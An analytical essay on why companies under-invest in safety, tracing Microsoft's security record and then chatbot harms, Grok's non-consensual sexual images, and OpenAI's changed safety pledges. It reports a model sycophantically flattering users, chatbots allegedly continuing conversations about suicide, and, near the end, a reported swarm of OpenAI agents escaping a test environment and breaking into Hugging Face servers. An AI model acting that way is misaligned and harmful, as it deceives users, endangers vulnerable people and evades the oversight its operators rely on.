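In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecure software at least as much as bad engineering does. Problems are likely when whoever can protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails. In one of Anderson's examples, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security.

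Software makers also had a reason to hurry. People want the programs that everyone else uses, and switching is expensive, so a firm that gets ahead early can end up with most of the market. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose applications attract users. Anderson wrote that it is therefore perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". If six months of security work would cut a firm's chance of winning a $10 billion market from 60 to 40 percent, the delay would cost it an expected $2 billion. The firm will ship without waiting unless the flaws would cost the firm itself, and not just its users, more than that.

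Buyers could not easily reward a more careful firm, because they could not tell which software was secure. Anderson compared this to George Akerlof's model of used cars, in which 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. Independent certificates could help, but under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, the software maker pays the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one. According to Microsoft (2003), Windows 2000 earned a certificate after more than two years of evaluation, at a higher level than any other general-purpose software. Microsoft soon used Windows 2000 as its example of how insecure its software had once been.

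### The worms and the Gates memo

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names three worms that led the company to change course. "I Love You" spread by email in 2000, and Code Red and Nimda spread in 2001, partly through Microsoft's web server, IIS. IIS ran by default, and many customers may not have known they had it. Infected machines attacked others, so owners who neglected security harmed other people.

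On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees that trustworthy computing was now the company's highest priority. When the company faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". He gave commercial reasons, arguing that customers would not use Microsoft's new internet products unless they trusted them, and that a flaw in one product damaged their opinion of the whole company.

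The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) suggested that Bill Gates's memo was a public-relations exercise, since Microsoft had taken years to stop its email program from launching malicious attachments automatically. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2002) hoped Gates was sincere but could not tell the memo from marketing. At that point the memo was only a promise, which Microsoft could have made without intending to keep it.

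Microsoft then ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to stop all development for 10 weeks of security training, testing and analysis, which comes to about 2,100 person-years of work. They found half of the bugs through threat modelling, in which staff work out how an attacker could abuse each part of a program.

The company also changed its default settings. Windows Server 2003 came with more than 20 services switched off or restricted, including IIS. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, said that wrong settings caused 95 percent of security problems. Like Meta's time limits for teenagers, these protective defaults apply to the many people who never change their settings.

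### Making the emergency routine

In 2004 Microsoft turned this work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes its stages. When a team began planning a product, a central security group assigned it an adviser. The team modelled threats while designing the product. While writing the code, it used automated tools to find common errors and fed the program malformed input to see whether it broke. Before release, the central group carried out its own Final Security Review. After release, engineers studied each reported flaw to learn how it had got past the earlier checks.

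Microsoft was making the process mandatory for any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used by organisations. This was still self-regulation, since the central group that reviewed the software was part of Microsoft, though independent of the product's developers. Its review informed top managers of the risks and was not a simple pass or fail. Lipner and Howard wrote that the benefits, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweighed the costs. Microsoft was therefore mostly supplying security that was in its own commercial interest.

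### What the vulnerability counts show

Microsoft reported that it issued 40 bulletins about critical or important flaws in Windows 2000 Server in the first 320 days after its release, but only 9 in the same period after the release of Windows Server 2003, a fall of 78 percent. It later reported a 63 percent reduction, counting individual flaws over a full year. Microsoft had to re-rate the older bulletins itself because its "important" category did not exist when Windows 2000 came out. In *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), the company maintained that it had applied the same rules to both products. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging, but thought it premature to claim conclusively that the process worked.

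A larger problem is that the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. Microsoft fixed 492 flaws in 2016 and 1,139 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026). In October 2026 it fixed 1,411 in a single monthly release, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) reported. The surge came from Microsoft using AI to search its code, so it is not evidence that the software suddenly got worse.

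Fixing thousands of flaws may also give little protection. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, which is only 1 percent of the total, and so has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but the stated hours imply the lower figures, which make the argument stronger.)

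AI could change this arithmetic, making security much worse before making it better. If it makes both sides' searches 100 times as productive, the defender finds 63 percent of the bugs in a year, but the attacker finds about 100 bugs, including about 37 that the defender missed. If searches become 1,000 times as productive, the defender finds nearly every bug, and the attacker will probably have no unfixed bug left to use.

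That calculation assumes that Microsoft fixes every bug it finds and that customers install every fix at once. Microsoft leaves the work of installing fixes to its customers. Infosecurity Magazine cites a survey in which 22 percent of British security chiefs had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid the monthly release of fixes.

Counts also give a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, but it assumes the attackers are human. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model produced demonstration attacks for 13 of 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited.

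### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

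The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm a user's identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and intended to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw let the key open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

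Companies limit this danger by replacing keys regularly. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts but still replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing those altogether in 2021 after a replacement led to a major outage. Stopping avoided further outages, which anger customers immediately, but created a larger problem that would go unnoticed until somebody stole an old key.

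The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff had written an alert that used a detailed record of who opened which mailbox, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Anderson had described this kind of pricing in 2001, using a French economist's explanation of why some railways left the roofs off third-class carriages. A roof cost little, but the discomfort persuaded passengers who could afford second class to buy second-class tickets. The review board wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security records.

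Microsoft also took months to correct a false reassurance. In September 2023 it said publicly that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file created when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, and admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, and still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

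The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and noted that other major cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after hackers broke into the company in 2009, and replaced keys automatically where it could. The board recalled Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

### How the priority had slipped

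In 2014 Microsoft broke up the group that had led the security effort. It dismissed some of the staff and divided the rest between its cloud and legal divisions, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014). Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote for Microsoft (2014) that he had designed the change and that it did not reflect a loss of focus. He argued that processes built for boxed software on a three-year cycle no longer suited cloud services, and that security staff would achieve more inside the engineering divisions.

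Former employees gave a less flattering account to the news organisation ProPublica in 2024. They said the team handling reports of flaws had lost influence after an initial burst of attention, and that product managers earned their pay by releasing new features. One said engineers in Azure, the cloud division, were promoted for launching something new but not for fixing security bugs.

Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that he had warned for years about a flaw that let hackers who had broken into a customer's own servers pose as legitimate users of its cloud services. His temporary fix would have made people sign in twice, but by his account, a product manager objected that this could endanger a huge Pentagon contract and would give up an advantage over a rival, Okta. Russian hackers used the flaw in the SolarWinds attack, which became public months after Harris left Microsoft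 in 2020.

Harris now works for a competitor, but three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings but said that several reviews had supported its assessment of the flaw and that the rest of the industry agreed.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* to "do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. He also tied part of senior executives' pay to security milestones. The link to pay addresses the incentive problem that the former employees described, although Microsoft sets the milestones and can change them.

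The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* reports the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, about 15 times the labour of the 2002 halt. The company moved its signing keys into protected hardware and now replaces them automatically, which repairs the weakness behind the 2023 intrusion. But Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes Microsoft's claim that this is the largest such effort ever, pointing out that this time the company did not stop developing its main products, as it had in 2002. Outsiders can see a halt in development but can't check how a company counts "equivalent" engineers.

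Later reports show further progress, but they measure it in different units, which makes the figures hard to compare. Microsoft said in April 2025 that 92 percent of employees' work accounts used sign-in methods that resist phishing. The November edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) gives 99.6 percent of employees and devices, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives 99.97 percent of "user/device pairs". A high percentage can still leave an opening, since the same Chinese group entered Microsoft's network in 2021 through a single engineer's account.

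Progress on the programme's wider objectives looks slower. In April 2025, Microsoft rated 5 of its 28 objectives as nearly complete and 11 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists 3 as having reached their target, 3 as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. The number with at least significant progress rose only from 16 to 18 in 15 months. These ratings also measure work done, and Microsoft assigns them itself.

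### Did Microsoft solve the problem or lose interest?

One reading is that a dominant firm fixed an expensive problem once its customers demanded it. This fits Anderson's theory well, because a company that has already won its market is freer to make its software secure. Dominance also shrinks the externality, because if nine out of ten computers run Windows, most of the machines an infected Windows computer attacks belong to other Microsoft customers.

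Microsoft then became a challenger again in cloud computing. When Nadella took over in 2014, Azure was far behind Amazon, so shipping quickly mattered more than it had for Windows. But competition doesn't fully explain the lapse, since Google and Amazon had better protections while competing for the same customers. Google had also been attacked, and may have learned more from that than from any customer's complaint.

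The other reading is that Microsoft's attention to security faded when the pressure did. The break-up of the security group and the former employees' accounts support this reading, and so does Nadella's need to repeat Gates's instruction 22 years later. But a decline in attention doesn't explain all of the 2023 failure, because Microsoft had never automated key replacement in its consumer system, even during the first campaign.

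The second reading fits more of the record. Gates was sincere enough to stop Windows development for 10 weeks, but later managers faced no penalty for favouring features again. Customers did little to punish Microsoft in 2024 either. Microsoft's *2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) reports that revenue rose 16 percent, to more than $245 billion, in the financial year in which the board published its findings. Many customers would have found it hard to leave. Public criticism from the government, itself a very large customer, therefore probably did more than lost sales to prompt the renewed effort.

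### What a rare AI catastrophe would lack

Microsoft's case is fairly encouraging about everyday failures of AI products, because customers notice them, complain and can often get a fix. But much of what made Microsoft act may be missing when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

Worms struck Microsoft's software repeatedly, so managers could see that their precautions weren't working. But an AI lab with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, and a lab ten times as safe has a 99 percent chance. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very little evidence of which kind of lab it was.

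Microsoft's customers also included governments and large companies with their own security staff. The State Department could detect the intrusion, get Microsoft's attention and threaten to buy elsewhere. Future victims of a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help have no contract with the company that made the model and no records to inspect. A government could use its buying power on their behalf, but only if it could see the danger beforehand.

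Finally, Microsoft could repair its mistakes. It cancelled the stolen key nine days after the State Department noticed the intrusion, and the hackers lost their access, although they kept the emails. A lab can also correct a model that runs on its own computers, but the correction would come too late for anyone who had already died. The lab would have to act before the first disaster, when users complain every day about a safeguard that wrongly refuses harmless requests and nobody sees the accident it prevents.

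## Chatbot harms to users and to people who never used them

Chatbots have hurt customers and outsiders, which allows a rough test of the argument that customers do little to protect outsiders. If the argument is right, a company should react faster and change more when its product hurts its own users than when it hurts outsiders. Families of users have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over suicides. The clearest harm to outsiders came from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale around the turn of 2026.

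### The lawsuits over suicide

Character.AI lets people chat with artificial characters, many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after growing deeply attached to some of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when her son began to mention self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

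Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter article by Orlins that takes the family's side, lists the figures in their complaint. ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and the conversations continued. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. These accounts could both be accurate, which would leave the question of whether a referral is enough if the chatbot then continues the conversation.

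No court has yet found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths. The best-known ruling so far concerned free speech. Character.AI invoked the First Amendment against Garcia's claims, as Carozza and Nossel noted, and in May 2025 the judge declined to accept that defence at such an early stage. This let the case continue, but the judge did not decide why Sewell died.

Outsiders also struggle to check the allegations. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that Character.AI chatbots urged users in 2025 to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour. The company had added safeguards before the test, so the result is weak evidence about how the earlier version behaved.

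### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because any group of 800 million people includes many suicidal people. The figures are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged, because rare conditions are hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce about 800,000 false alarms, equal to two thirds of the reported total.

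OpenAI also reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. If each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation that hard a week, about 108,000 of them would get a faulty reply. The real number is probably lower, since OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, but outsiders cannot calculate it. Still, no US law forced OpenAI to publish its estimate of how many vulnerable people rely on its product, and a plaintiff can now cite that estimate as proof that the company knew.

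### The update that flattered everybody

OpenAI made its fastest correction before the Raine lawsuit. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Users posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

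OpenAI explained that it had made the mistake of adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off. But users in a trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the update. It promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

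No court or regulator had to intervene, so this is the best evidence that unhappy customers can make a lab fix a problem. But customers' ratings had also helped cause the problem, and when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, users complained until it restored the model in 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app only on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. By then families were suing, alleging that GPT-4o was a defective product. Customer pressure makes a chatbot safer only when customers dislike the dangerous behaviour, and many people enjoy flattery.

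### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Most of the other changes followed lawsuits or attention from Washington.

| When | Company | What it changed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Messages pointing users to a suicide helpline | Garcia's lawsuit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A more restricted model for teenagers | A lawsuit by two Texas families |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raine lawsuit and a Senate hearing with bereaved parents |
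| October 2025 | OpenAI | Plans to test new models for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies | The Raine lawsuit and a federal inquiry into companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks | More lawsuits, the same inquiry and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates users' ages and restricts those who seem under 18 | Seven more lawsuits in November |

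Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was the most expensive of these. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) cites court documents that put the company's American accounts at 21 million, including more than 2.1 million whose users gave an age under 18. By those figures, the ban, which came 13 months after Garcia sued, closed the company's main product to about a tenth of its American accounts.

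OpenAI's parental controls cost much less, because they work only if a parent links an account to the teenager's. Those parents can get an alert when OpenAI thinks the teenager may be in acute distress. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT notified nobody when he asked it about ending his life. He died 23 days later, in April 2026, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If the family had not linked their accounts, OpenAI's alert system could not have warned his parents. Like Meta's optional time limits, the controls are least useful to families who don't realize they need them.

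Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that after the lawsuit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but a month later it relaxed some of its restrictions on conversations about mental health.

### The companies' defences and the state of the cases

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It told the court that he misused the product and broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and had sought help from people who ignored him. The second argument is stronger, because a jury will have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. If courts accepted the first, a company could escape liability to suicidal users by forbidding them to mention suicide. The chat logs are under seal, so the public can't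 judge whether the family quoted them fairly.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. More suits followed, and on 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

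State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. The October suits chiefly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Examples include the minimum age OpenAI gave for its app and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. If the states win, careless public statements about safety will become much riskier for labs, although some may respond by promising less.

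Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's lawsuit and four others, on undisclosed terms. Google was a defendant because it had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and staff, so the lawsuits were only part of its financial trouble. The settlements were still neither final nor paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, which cited Reuters.

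At auction, a new company called Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and business, and Disney offered $20 million for a technology licence, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A Delaware judge is due to consider the sales on 7 December. The case is a small example of the judgment-proof problem, since families with claims must compete with the company's other creditors for whatever it is worth. Google's 2024 deal was worth $2.7 billion, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. That is about 60 times the combined cash in the two bids. Google can still pay its part of the settlements, but families suing a start-up without such a partner would have nobody else to pay them.

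The sale also puts Character.AI's promises to its users in doubt. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the chief executive says the new owner is committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. But Infobae reports that a group of states told the court that the contract does not oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data. Some of the chats contain users' accounts of self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Character.AI has excluded the accounts of under-18s from the sale.

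### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI then owned, found that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok posted the result publicly. The victims had not requested these images, and many had no dealings with xAI.

The best available estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long been in conflict with Musk. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

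Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum. The figure implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone makes any total from 18,000 to 28,000 plausible. The center also counted images of people in swimwear. It did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from invented images. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images.

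X and xAI changed their position several times within about two weeks. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* (2026) reports that xAI first answered Reuters' questions by accusing the media of lying, and that Musk responded to complaints with laughing emojis. X then put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited Grok's image-making in replies to paying subscribers, so fewer people could abuse the tool, but those who brought in money still could. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

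IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on Grok in June, months after that pledge.

### Regulators and the EU ban

Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to respond and then opened a formal investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission and Ireland's data protection regulator later opened their own investigations.

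The regulators have taken much longer to reach decisions. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, and the Commission's investigation was still open in December. The early investigations may have worked mainly as a threat, since X imposed its strictest limit two days after Ofcom opened its investigation.

European law had already required X to assess the risks of its own service. Vergnolle found that one of X's three annual risk reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", and that none of them mentioned Grok, which was the part of the service most likely to fail. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

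The scandal also led the EU to change its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 the law has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Providers can still sell a general image generator in the EU if it has "adequate technical safeguards" against such use, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. This rule works somewhat like negligence law. But the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies can't yet be sure what counts as adequate.

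Enforcement has started slowly. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act. Google, Apple and Meta are much easier to identify and fine than an anonymous website, and the Commission asked them the same day what they were doing about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

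### When a chatbot's user hurts somebody else

OpenAI also faces lawsuits over harm to people other than the user. In June 2025 its systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old Canadian, for planning gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports 30 lawsuits by people who were at the school, in addition to seven by victims' families. The plaintiffs allege that the team handling public relations overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI says the claims about its internal decisions are false.

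OpenAI's defence in these cases is mostly about whom it owes a duty to. It argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

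Protecting outsiders can also mean acting against a customer. A company that wants to keep its users shares some interests with a user in despair, but if it reports violent conversations to the police, it may lose users who value their privacy, and some of the people it reports will be innocent. Even so, OpenAI told the Canadian government within weeks of the shooting that it had changed its criteria for alerting the police and would now report an account like Van Rootselaar's.

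### Did customers get a better response?

On speed, the prediction does badly.

| Case | Who suffered | Time from public alarm to the main change |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Users | 3 days |
| Raine v. OpenAI | A user | 5 weeks, to parental controls |
| Garcia v. Character.AI | A user | 13 months, to the end of open-ended chat for minors |
| Grok's images | Outsiders | About 2 weeks, to the limit on editing real people |
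| Tumbler Ridge | Outsiders | About 2 weeks, to new criteria for alerting police |

Choosing each case's "main" change takes some judgment. For example, Character.AI added helpline messages almost immediately, and using that date would make the company look much faster. But it is hard to choose dates that would make the companies look consistently slower to help outsiders than users.

The prediction fits somewhat better with how far the companies went. Character.AI shut minors out of its main product, while X kept its image generator and imperfectly blocked one use of it. The people making the images were X's customers, so every restriction took something away from them. This gave X a stronger reason to be reluctant than a company has in the usual externality, where customers merely don't care about the victims.

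Two cases can't show that the responses differed because the victims did. The companies also differed, and one with a safety team of two or three people might have been just as careless about its own users. Grok's images were public, so journalists and researchers could count them within days, while Adam Raine's conversations became public only through a lawsuit. Sexual images of children are also clearly illegal in many countries, whereas courts are still deciding what a chatbot company owes a suicidal user. Either the public evidence or the clearer law could have made governments act faster against X and hidden a real tendency among companies to neglect outsiders.

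Even the distinction between customers and outsiders is unclear. Most people use ChatGPT for free, so a harmed user may never have paid OpenAI, and some of the women in Grok's images were themselves users of X.

A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. OpenAI took five weeks to introduce parental controls after the Raine lawsuit and about two weeks to change its criteria for contacting police after Tumbler Ridge. This is the reverse of what the prediction implies. But building parental controls takes longer than rewriting a policy, and a national government was demanding answers from OpenAI after the shooting.

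## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised and later changed

Chatbot companies changed their products after people got hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made promises about dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet, such as an AI system escaping human control. When a lab weakens such a promise, there is no victim to complain, so outsiders have to learn about it from the lab's own documents and from former employees.

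### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power). Later in the document, OpenAI wrote that this amount would be spread "over the next four years" and that it expected many teams to contribute.

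OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it seemed. The 20 percent referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed as the company grew. If a lab with 100 units of computing power sets aside 20 and then triples its total every year, those 20 units are 20 percent of the total in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second and 0.7 percent in the fourth. On a narrower reading, the 20 units had to last all four years, an average of 5 a year.

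OpenAI seems not to have delivered even the fixed amount. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the company never gave the team the promised compute. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web). OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the team into its other research, which might justify moving the staff but doesn't explain why the team reportedly never received the compute.

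Because "many teams" could contribute, OpenAI could also count almost any safety-related work towards the 20 percent, and it named no outsider to check. Almost nothing bound OpenAI to the pledge when it was made. The pledge may still cost the company money, since the states that sued it in October 2026 cite the pledge as an example of a misleading claim.

Later safety teams at OpenAI did not last long either. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had moved the preparedness team's work to staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the people leading this work all reported to its head of safety. Microsoft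 gave a similar defense for breaking up its security group in 2014. Such a change can make sense, but outsiders will find it harder to notice cuts to work that is spread across several departments.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

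The reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a rival's chatbot, OpenAI loses some customers by blocking the same instructions on ChatGPT and stops only the people who won't bother to switch. A determined terrorist would switch, but an impulsive or lazy one might not, so a second unguarded system still adds some danger, especially if it has many more users than the first.

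The clause also lets the least careful lab lead the others to lower their standards. OpenAI's conditions limit how far its own standards could fall, but OpenAI decides whether those conditions are met, and it would do so while losing business to the less careful rival.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It told AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three then posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", KSL reported. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors and asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

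Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests (Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

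OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in the Financial Express, quotes OpenAI's statement that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI did not specify the breach. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

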